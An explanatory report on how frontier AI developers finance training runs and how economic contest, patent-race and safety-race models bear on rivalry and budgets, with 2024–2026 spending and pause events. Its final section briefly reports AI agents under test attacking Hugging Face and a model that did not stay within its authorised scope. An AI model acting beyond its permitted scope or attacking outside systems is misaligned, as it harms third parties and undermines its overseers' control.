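Retained profit is the simplest source of funding because a company can spend it without persuading a bank or new shareholders. Selling shares brings in money the company never has to repay, but it dilutes existing owners and depends on what investors think the company is worth. Loans keep ownership unchanged as long as the borrower can pay the interest. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, according to thezvi, which is one notch below what lenders regard as a safe investment. The company also has a bank credit line of about $15 billion.

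Convertible notes are loans that can be converted into shares. In March 2026, Anthropic gained the right to issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of them to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a *Fortune* report. The interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and so is less able to pay, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price.

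Equipment leases let a developer use chips without buying them or borrowing the purchase price. In a deal announced in October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to a company created for the deal. The company will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Anthropic's rent will repay the lenders.

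Broadcom has promised to pay the difference if Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount owed to the lenders. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's total liability could reach about $43 billion. The resale price is a concern because, as Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA points out, TPUs are harder to lease to somebody else than Nvidia's chips, since fewer customers can use them.

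Rivalry among chipmakers has encouraged these deals. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged an earlier $35 billion deal in June 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang then pushed for a bigger programme for his company, according to Mint's *Wall Street pledged to mobilize $500 billion for Nvidia*. Wall Street firms pledged to mobilise $500 billion but had provided none of it when Mint reported. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer such support to compete with Nvidia, which already helps some large customers with financing. Competition to sell chips can therefore raise training budgets too, by giving developers money they might not get from lenders alone.

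### Whether the deals are circular

Some of Anthropic's suppliers finance their own sales. In 2023, Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services. Critics call such arrangements circular, because the supplier can present the money it gets back as evidence of demand. Investors who rely on the reported sales may overestimate how much computing power customers would buy without the supplier's money.

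The usual defence of circular financing is that suppliers in many industries help customers to buy, and that AI companies' own customers pay with money from outside the circle. For Anthropic in 2026, the figures mostly support this defence. Amazon and Google have invested about $41 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $35 billion more. Anthropic owes them at least $231 billion for computing, so all of their money would cover only about a third of the debt. Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded its compute bill of $18.8 billion. Nearly half of its revenue in the first six months came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but most of the buyers there are other businesses. In the November share sale, suppliers provided about 22% of the money Anthropic received.

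The criticism applies better to OpenAI in 2025. It paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, more than it earned from all its customers, and investors had to supply the rest. The Broadcom deals are also a strong example, since Broadcom may lend Anthropic the money to rent Broadcom's equipment and bear part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying.

Circular financing can pay for real chips that developers use to train real models, but the risk for a forecast is that many sources of money could shrink at the same time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that supplier guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If demand for AI fell, developers would lose revenue, chipmakers would have to cover bad leases, and cloud companies would have less to invest.

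### How many could fund a run

A company can be able to afford one training run without having a research programme large enough to justify it. If final runs take 10% to 23% of research compute spending, as Denain and Wu estimated, a company that spends $1 billion a year on them needs an annual research compute budget of about $4 billion to $10 billion.

At $100 million, seven companies can certainly pay: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Alibaba and ByteDance probably can as well. At the budgets they disclosed, MiniMax and Z.ai could have paid only by giving up about half or more of a year's research compute. The total may be ten or more.

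The same seven developers have enough money for a $1 billion run. Evidence of a research programme large enough to include one is strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's rough split implies that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, and Anthropic spent an estimated $5.9 billion or more on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Google very likely has a programme of that size, and Meta probably does. SpaceXAI is less certain, but it spent an estimated $500 million on Grok 4 in 2025, which makes a $1 billion run plausible. Two developers are therefore well-documented payers and three are probable ones. Amazon and Microsoft could also pay for such a run if they chose to, but little is known about their own frontier programmes.

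All seven developers could probably find $10 billion for a single run, given the sums they have recently earned or raised. This is much less certain for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which depend more on investors' confidence than the other four do. A run of that size would normally go with a research budget of about $43 billion to $100 billion a year, and none of the seven is known to have one that large. OpenAI's entire compute bill for 2026, including the cost of serving customers, was expected to be $50 billion.

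A $10 billion run would also need more computing power than OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the budget covers 5 billion hours, or 2.3 million H100s running for 90 days. Epoch AI expects the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple during 2026, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of nearly 7 million H100s. The run would then take up about a third of OpenAI's capacity for three months, while its competitors used theirs to serve customers and test new ideas.

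## What economic models say about rivalry and spending

A developer that can fund a $10 billion training run still has to decide whether it is worth the money, which depends on how much a stronger model would earn and what rivals are doing. Economists have studied such decisions for decades, often with models in which firms spend money to win a prize.

### A contest for one prize

In the standard model, the Tullock contest, each of *n* firms spends money to win a prize worth *V*. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent, and the losers get nothing back. If one firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, the firm's expected profit is

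$$\frac{x}{x+Y}\,V - x$$

The firm raises its spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If all the firms are alike, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V \qquad \text{and in total} \qquad nx = \frac{n-1}{n}\,V$$

Suppose leadership in AI is worth $1 trillion in future profits. Two firms competing for it would spend $250 billion each, or $500 billion in total, while five would spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total. Adding rivals therefore raises the industry's total spending but can lower the largest single budget, because each firm has a smaller chance of winning. The largest single budget matters more for forecasting the size of the largest training run, and in this model it is highest with two firms.

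These sums cover spending over the whole contest on everything that improves a firm's chances, including staff and marketing, so they are not yearly training budgets. The formula can also be used to estimate the prize from the spending. If five firms each spend $100 billion over the contest, the formula implies that they value the prize at about $625 billion.

How much firms spend also depends on how strongly spending affects the outcome. A slightly better model might win most of the customers. Economists represent this by raising each firm's spending to a power *τ* before calculating the shares. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the expected payoff in such contests, from which the spending can be calculated. The table uses the same $1 trillion prize.

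| Number of firms | Each firm, *τ* = 1 | Total, *τ* = 1 | Each firm, *τ* = 1.5 | Total, *τ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $375 billion | $750 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $333 billion | $1 trillion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion on average | $1 trillion on average |
| 7 | $122 billion | $857 billion | $143 billion on average | $1 trillion on average |

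With *τ* at 1.5, three firms are enough for total spending to equal the value of the prize, so none of them expects a profit. If customers tend to stay with their current supplier, the prize is only the profit that could move between firms, and spending falls in proportion.

Real developers value winning differently, and this inequality reduces spending. Suppose one firm values winning at $1 trillion and its only rival values it at $500 billion, perhaps because the rival has fewer ways to sell its models. By the same calculation, the stronger firm spends $222 billion and the weaker one $111 billion. The stronger firm spends less than it would against an equal rival, even though it values winning just as much.

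Developers also compete repeatedly, releasing new models every few months. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that, in contests with many rounds, expected total spending stays below the value of the prize, partly because falling behind discourages a firm from continuing to compete. The upper limit on spending rises with the number of rounds a firm needs to win. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives an example in which the cost of effort rises with its square and doubling the prize quadruples the money spent, which can then exceed the prize. That example assumes many contestants, however, so it is a poor match for a handful of AI developers.

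The Tullock formula gives zero spending for a single firm. A real monopolist would still train AI models, since better ones would attract more customers and earn more from each. The Tullock contest leaves out this incentive because its prize is fixed, so it can only show how much of the spending comes from rivalry.

### Patent races and fixed costs

Patent-race models also describe how spending leads to winning. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes one investment at the start, which sets its chance of a breakthrough in any month. The first firm to succeed takes the prize. If doubling the investment always doubles that chance, and firms don't mind waiting, the race is equivalent to a Tullock contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total investment. Loury found that an extra rival lowers each firm's investment but makes the breakthrough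 come sooner.

A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reversed the result for individual firms by assuming that a firm pays only until somebody wins. With more rivals, the race is likely to end sooner, so a faster rate of spending costs less in total than it would with fewer rivals, and each firm chooses a higher rate. AI developers pay in both ways. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft large sums whether or not it uses their capacity, which resembles the upfront investment in Loury's model. Its SpaceXAI contract, which it can soon leave at 90 days' notice, is closer to Lee and Wilde's version. Patent-race theory therefore doesn't predict in general whether one more rival would raise a given developer's budget.

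Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) that competition in such races can push research faster than is best for society. In these early models, each firm made a single investment choice, as Fudenberg and Koh note when reviewing the field in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Later models let firms watch each other's progress and respond, so a firm that falls behind may lose its reason to keep spending.

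John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) fits AI development better than models of patent races do, because several AI developers can earn money at once and no patent decides a single winner. In some industries, a growing market attracts more firms. Sutton showed that in others, the existing firms spend more on quality or advertising. They pay these costs once, however much they sell, so a larger market makes the same improvement more profitable. Newcomers have to match the higher spending, so the industry stays concentrated.

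In a simple version of Sutton's model, *N* equal firms share a market with total sales of *S*. Each firm's spending on quality is

$$F = \frac{2S}{\beta}\cdot\frac{(N-1)^2}{N^3}$$

where *β* is the percentage by which costs rise when quality rises by 1%. If *β* is 4, a model that is 10% better costs about 46% more. Three firms then each spend 7.4% of total sales on quality and still make a profit. With a fourth firm, each would earn 6.25% of total sales before paying for quality and would have to spend 7.0%, so the fourth firm stays out. A market of $100 billion supports three firms with budgets of $7.4 billion each. A market of $1 trillion also supports three, but their budgets are $74 billion.

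In Sutton's account, budgets depend mainly on the size of the market, and the number of developers can stay small even when sales multiply. The argument requires that improving quality mostly raises fixed costs rather than the cost of serving each customer. AI only partly meets that condition, because a larger model also costs more to run. Still, serving customers accounted for only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026.

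### Whether revenue grows faster than cost

Some models lead to much higher spending because each improvement is worth more than the one before. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, starts from the observation that wages are very unequal in a way that fits earnings rising exponentially with skill. He then applies the same reasoning to firms that train chatbots. A person or firm that invests *I* expects to gain

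$$A\,e^{\,c\,\mu(I)+\frac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2} - I$$

Here *μ*(*I*) is the average skill that the investment buys, *σ* is the spread of skill around that average, *c* is how strongly technology rewards skill, and *A* sets the general level of earnings. Under many assumptions about *μ*(*I*), there is no best amount to invest, because each extra dollar eventually returns more than the last. The firm therefore invests everything it can borrow.

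The conclusion depends on how quickly skill grows with investment. If skill grows only with the logarithm of investment, earnings grow in proportion to *I* raised to the power *c*. With *c* below 1, doubling the investment less than doubles the earnings, so the firm invests a finite amount. Kuhle estimates *c* at about 0.058 for the United States in 2024, but this figure comes from household incomes and IQ scores, so it can't be used to estimate the returns on a better chatbot.

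Kuhle also models competition by splitting the reward for skill into two parts, one for being good and one for being better than others. An investor counts both parts, but the second cancels out when everyone improves together. If the second part is half the reward, the private return on extra skill is twice the return to society. Rivalry then leads firms to overinvest even when they could have stopped at a finite sum.

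Kuhle cites as evidence the roughly $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Google planned $185 billion in capital spending after a year with $165 billion in cash flow. That is consistent with firms spending up to their limits, but a company with good credit would also borrow for an investment it expected to be profitable. If Kuhle is right, the best guide to a training budget is how much money investors and lenders will provide, and the number of rivals matters mainly if it changes that amount.

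*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, compares revenue and cost in a similar way. In its model, a developer chooses a capability between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods can achieve. Compute rises with capability to the power 1 + *α*, and the amount customers will pay rises with capability at an elasticity of *λ*. When *λ* is at least 1 + *α*, that amount grows at least as fast as the energy bill, and a developer in a large enough market chooses a capability of 1. When *λ* is lower, energy costs limit the developer sooner.

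Gui and Dai then add a second developer. Each developer chooses a capability, then a price. Competition can lower the private return to extra capability because the two share the market and because revenue responds less to improvements when both make them. Either developer might therefore train a weaker model than a monopolist would. This effect shrinks as the market grows. In one of their calibrated examples, both developers choose frontier capability once market potential exceeds $170.5 billion, even if they have to use fossil power. In a small market, only one developer survives.

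In the contest model, competition never shrinks the prize. In practice, rivals also compete on price, so some of the prize goes to customers. Forecasters who assume that competition always raises budgets must also assume that it leaves enough profit to pay for them. The second assumption seems plausible for AI at present but is far from certain.

### Models that lose value as rivals advance

A competitor's new model can make an existing one less valuable without changing it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) bases its theory of the AI industry on this effect. In the theory, when prices are equal, each developer's market share is its capability raised to a power *θ*, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all developers. The exponent *θ* measures how much customers care about having the better model. If *θ* is 2 and one of two equal rivals becomes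 20% more capable, the other's share falls from 50% to 41%. If *θ* is 10, it falls to 14%.

Zhang and Zhang derive the rate at which a developer's model loses value when it stops improving while the technological frontier advances:

$$\delta = \delta_0 + \left[1+\theta\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\right] g$$

Here *δ*₀ covers ordinary wear and maintenance, and *g* is the yearly growth of the frontier. With *θ* at 2 and *g* at 30%, the value falls at a rate of 60% a year with two developers and 78% with five, before ordinary wear. A developer behind the leader loses value even faster. Zhang and Zhang conclude that even the leader must keep investing a minimum share of revenue to hold its position. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

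A developer must spend that minimum to keep up, but doing so may not be profitable. Zhang and Zhang calculate that the value of a further improvement is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the developer's market share. For *N* equal developers, this is (*N* − 1)/*N*², the same expression as in the Tullock contest, so each developer's incentive to improve is again strongest when there are two. With more developers, keeping up costs more and each improvement earns less, so some may drop out.

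A rival's advance can also affect leaders and followers differently. Zhang and Zhang state that it always lowers the value of further improvement, but their proof covers only developers with less than half the market. A leader whose market share falls from 60% to 50% has slightly more to gain from improving than before, according to the same formula. A challenge might therefore lead a dominant developer to raise its budget and a small one to give up.

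Zhang and Zhang assume the rate at which the frontier advances in this model. Developers have to respond to that advance, but their combined spending doesn't speed it up, so the model can't show how far rivals would push each other's budgets.

### Races to arrive first

Several papers from 2026 treat AI development as a race to build a very capable system, with a risk of catastrophe along the way. They focus on speed and safety, and most barely address sums of money. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between zero and a maximum. Going faster costs nothing, but it can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both race at full speed. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and at high risk, permanent racing is not sustainable. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the risk is high relative to profits,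 each firm would stop if and only if the others did. Rivalry can therefore hold spending back when firms fear the same disaster and can see what the others are doing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms above a critical market size race even though they expect to lose from reaching their goal. A firm that stays out still faces the danger if another carries on, so racing can be its better option. Splitting the industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. But that comparison holds total resources fixed, so it covers how firms use their money and not how much they would raise.

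The model with the most detail on computing power is Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each of *N* labs chooses what share of its compute to put into research on more capable models. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole race. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

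$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is the effect of a month's head start on a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs and Gan's values, the threshold is a reduction of about 0.083 in cumulative hazard, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. At Gan's assumed 75% probability of catastrophe, a reduction of that size lowers the probability by about two percentage points. If the labs could agree on a common research share, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0025 in cumulative hazard.

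More rivals raise this threshold. In Gan's calculations, two labs each put 11% of their compute into capability research, three each put in 50%, and four each put in 95%, the most the model allows. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a fourth lab could nearly double the research compute of the other three, even if none of them bought more chips.

These figures follow from the model's assumptions and do not measure any real lab. Gan chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their compute on research, so the 50% was an input. It is close to Epoch AI's rough estimate of OpenAI's split in 2025, but that does not test the model. Gan's labs also earn nothing from customers along the way, so they give up less than a real developer would when they move chips from customers to research. The rise in research share from two to four labs depends on assuming that each new lab makes the others'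 research less dangerous, leaving the industry's total risk unchanged at a given research share. When Gan instead keeps the danger from each lab fixed, research shares can fall as labs are added.

In Gan's model, total compute doubles every six months regardless of what the labs do. His results therefore cover only how rivalry affects the division of existing computing power. They don't cover how much computing power a developer buys, which also influences its training budget.

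### How long a lead lasts

The value of a lead depends heavily on how soon rivals catch up. Suppose a better model earns its developer an extra $50 billion a year until others match it. If that takes three years, the lead is worth $150 billion, and in a Tullock contest, two firms would each spend $37.5 billion to win it. If rivals need only six months, the lead is worth $25 billion, and each would spend $6.25 billion.

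Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so research slows to the pace the labs would have chosen together. In Gan's example, research then uses 0.06% of compute instead of 50%. Gan notes that actual publication has a much weaker effect because labs publish late and keep some of their research private. Followers may also wait for others to do the expensive work. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, firms sometimes delay their entry to learn from rivals' experiments. Strong first-mover advantages instead lead firms to deploy too early.

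A lead can also shrink without any copying. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold every year, with somebody who spends $1,000 on a model every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues measure quality by loss, which is a model's error in predicting text, and use a published scaling law in which loss depends on compute *C*:

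$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

The leader's advantage peaks after about 3.3 years, when the leader spends roughly 70 times as much as its rival and its loss is about 0.20 lower. After ten years, the leader spends about 340,000 times as much, but its advantage has fallen to about 0.09 because neither model's loss can go below 1.7. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

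Market data only partly supports this. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap-to-run models had closed much of the gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their comparison by model size, a rough proxy for training compute, was inconclusive. Some cheap models may also come from developers that spend heavily on research, which would make their quality weak evidence that small budgets are enough.

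A smaller advantage in loss may still be worth a lot of money. If customers nearly always choose the best model, as with a high *θ* in Zhang and Zhang's model, a tiny improvement can decide who gets the sale. Gundlach and colleagues also find that a lead lasts longer on tasks with several steps, where a model has to get every step right. They are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which frontier developers now rely on and which can teach a model things that ordinary human text does not contain.

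How long a developer's lead lasts also affects whether AI services become monopolies or commodities. A developer with lasting protection from rivals can charge prices high enough to recover the cost of very expensive training runs and fund larger models. If rivals can soon offer a close substitute, prices fall towards the cost of running the models, and one large unprofitable run could be enough to stop training budgets from growing. Many outcomes are possible between these extremes, such as in cloud computing, where a few large sellers earn healthy margins.

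So far, AI looks more like cloud computing than like a commodity. Anthropic had a high margin in the first half of 2026 even though several rivals sell comparable models. The margin had been close to zero a year earlier, so it may not be stable. Zhang and Zhang describe one route to monopoly, in which a better model attracts more users, whose data improves it further. If that data accumulates faster than it goes out of date, the market they model tips towards a single winner. But models need regular retraining as the world changes, so a follower can't copy a leader once and then stop spending.

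### Limits on funds

None of these researchers fitted a model to AI developers' actual spending. Zhang and Zhang, like Gundlach and colleagues, take their main parameters from scaling laws. Gui and Dai use data on electricity markets, renewable energy and AI demand, while Gan takes his main targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The papers can therefore support a claim about whether rivalry raises or lowers spending under stated assumptions, but not an estimate of next year's training budgets.

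Whether rivalry raises or lowers spending depends mostly on the size of the prize, how much of it the winner takes, how quickly others can imitate, and how much money each firm can raise. Most models ignore differences in how much firms can raise, although these are large among AI developers. In the Tullock contest with five firms and a $1 trillion prize, each firm maximizes its profit by spending $160 billion. If three of them can raise only $50 billion each, the other two face weaker competition and would each spend about $235 billion, nearly as much as if they were the only two firms in the contest. If all five could raise only $50 billion each, they would each spend that amount.

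## Whether rivals' moves raise training budgets

Developers' behaviour since 2024 suggests that rivalry makes them commit money sooner and changes what they spend it on. It is unknown how much lower their training budgets would be without rivals, because several other causes would produce similar behaviour. If rivalry has a strong effect, developers should increase their planned spending after a competitor launches a model or raises money. They should also give up current sales or profit for research, and keep spending even while saying they would prefer everyone to slow down together.

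### Launches, funding rounds and new spending plans

Most announcements cover capex or whole building programmes, so they are only indirect evidence about training. The main ones came in this order:

- **July 2024.** Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capex of $13.2 billion for the quarter, 91% more than a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Its spending on building AI models doubled to $2.2 billion.
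- **January to March 2025.** OpenAI announced a $500 billion infrastructure plan and then a $40 billion funding round. In between, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet while closing a round that valued it at more than $60 billion.
- **June and July 2025.** Meta reorganised its AI work around a new "superintelligence" lab and sought $29 billion from private investors for data centres, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI released Grok 4. On 14 July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, according to Reuters' *Superintelligence Quest Inspires Zuckerberg to Pledge Hundreds of Billions* (2025). Two weeks later, Meta forecast that its capex would grow by a similarly large amount in 2026.
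- **August and September 2025.** OpenAI released GPT-5. Anthropic closed another round, worth $13 billion by its own account and $17 billion according to Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. By then, Meta had committed at least $600 billion to US data centres and operations through 2028.
- **July and August 2026.** Alphabet raised its capex plan for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). In August, Zuckerberg published an essay defending Meta's infrastructure spending, as described in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026).

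Meta's case fits the rivalry explanation best. Within months of OpenAI's two announcements, it reorganised, raised its spending plans and offered researchers multi-million-dollar pay packages to leave other companies. The pay offers are plainly a response to rivals, though salaries fall outside a training budget as defined here. But Meta also had more money to spend. On the day it forecast higher capex for 2026, it reported a 36% rise in quarterly net income to $18.3 billion (Fortune, 2025).

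The order of events is generally weak evidence that a rival's move caused a budget increase. Developers launch models and raise money so often that almost any new spending plan will follow a rival's announcement within weeks, even if the developer ignores its competitors. Developers also learn from a rival's successful launch that a method works and that customers will pay for the result. A developer might raise its budget because of that information rather than fear of falling behind. To separate these two motives, researchers would need a launch that threatened a rival's sales but gave it no new information, and such launches are probably rare.

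Google's $2.2 billion is closer to a training budget than any of the capex figures, although it isn't broken down into computing power and staff. At that rate, Google would spend $8.8 billion a year. This spending doubled at about the same pace as capex, which suggests that in 2024 Google was expanding its model development along with its data centres.

### Why executives fear underinvesting

Executives have said they would rather spend too much than too little. In July 2024, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet, whether the industry might be overbuilding. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). SiliconANGLE's report has "significantly" instead of "dramatically". Pichai said Google could use any spare infrastructure elsewhere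 in its business, while failing to be "at the front" would have much worse consequences.

Zuckerberg made a similar argument on the podcast *Access* in September 2025. He thought an AI bubble was "quite possible" and said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but added, "I actually think the risk is higher on the other side" (quoted in Molla, *Zuckerberg*). The $600 billion he was defending is not all for AI, since Meta's finance chief said it covers all of the company's US data centres and domestic operations, including new hires (Fortune, 2025).

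A standard formula for ordering stock before demand is known, the newsvendor model, shows what such beliefs imply. If each unit of missing capacity costs a company *c*ᵤ and each unit of spare capacity costs it *c*ₒ, the company does best to build enough to meet demand with probability

$$\frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the company should build enough to meet demand in 75% of possible outcomes. It would then expect to have spare capacity three times out of four, so a surplus wouldn't prove that the decision to build was a mistake.

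A company with rivals loses more from a shortage, because customers who can't get service may move to a competitor and stay there. A monopolist would also lose sales, but could expect many of those customers to wait. Pichai's remark about being at the front suggests he was thinking partly of competitors. Zuckerberg's remark could equally reflect rivalry or a belief that AI will be extremely valuable to whoever builds it.

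Pichai was answering an analyst who had asked about the return on Google's investment, and Zuckerberg was defending a commitment Meta had already made. Both had reasons to argue for spending, so their statements are good evidence of how executives justify large budgets to investors but weaker evidence of how they set those budgets. Both were also talking about infrastructure in general, most of which serves purposes other than training.

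### Sales given up for research

Anthropic's prospectus provides harder evidence. Anthropic has consistently lacked the computing power to meet customer demand, Tom's Hardware reports from the filing. Yet serving customers took at most 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Over the same period, compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold.

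Some of that computing power could have earned money immediately. Each dollar spent serving customers brought in an average of $6.84 in revenue. At that rate, moving a tenth of the research and internal compute to customers would have added about $4 billion. The true amount is probably lower, since nobody outside the company knows how much demand went unmet or how much those customers would have paid.

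This strongly suggests that Anthropic gives up current sales for research. Its short-notice purchases of capacity in the third quarter also suggest this. If that capacity was for customers, Anthropic chose to pay a premium rather than take more chips from its researchers.

But a company can give up sales to keep chips for research without responding to rivals. A monopolist would do the same if it expected a better model to bring in more revenue later. The prospectus doesn't disclose how Anthropic divides its compute, and the research share includes internal uses of Claude that may have little to do with training. Some chips may also be better suited to research or to serving customers, although Anthropic describes its computing power as a single shared resource.

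Anthropic's prices are better evidence of competition. In September 2026, it released Opus 5.5, which costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, even though a company with more demand than it can serve would normally charge more. Anthropic attributes the saving to a lower price and better efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. Competition for customers is a likely reason it passed on some of the gain, though a company trying to expand the market might have done the same.

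### Faster releases and smaller runs

Rivalry can also make a final training run smaller. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that this probably happened with GPT-5, which OpenAI released six months after GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that more post-training could improve a model considerably, but applying it to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were releasing new models every few months.

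OpenAI's spending on research compute grew by roughly $3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, even though its most prominent final training run shrank. The money could go to experiments, data and smaller models.

Besides time pressure, OpenAI may have chosen the smaller run because a smaller model is cheaper to serve. That saving matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users, and a developer without rivals would want it too. OpenAI has not published the compute used for either model, so even the claim that GPT-5 used less is an estimate.

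Anthropic also "sprinted to keep pace with competitors" in the days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a magazine profile shared on Readwise. It was closing its funding round at the same time, so it might have lost investors as well as customers if the model had been late or disappointing. Both cases suggest that rivalry affects release dates more directly than the size of training runs.

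### Calls to slow down and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", argued that developers must coordinate to slow the race.

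In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He argued that commercial incentives can create a "race to the bottom", and that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a developer that slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage. Amodei proposed embedded outside evaluators, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination.

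Not all leading developers say they would prefer to slow down together. Altman agreed with the need to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman didn't think developers had to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. But Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

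Those who say that rivals' moves raise training budgets have commercial interests in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A joint slowdown could help a leader keep its position. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Musk's company earns rent from Anthropic's use of its data centres. However, a slower race might also give his own models time to catch up.

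OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work without waiting for an agreement:

- **OpenAI, August.** It paused some training of its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, for about two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra to selected customers six days later.
- **OpenAI, September.** It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported that month in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the following months, OpenAI announced still more powerful models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*.
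- **Anthropic, February to June.** It held back its model Mythos. Amodei later wrote that this had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.
- **Anthropic, November to January.** It postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had released Opus 5.5 in September and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

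Amodei announced the six-week delay on 30 November, in a second essay. He called it "very substantial in a race" whose leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

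Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see pre-training begin. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, so Anthropic considered it a possible commercial cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

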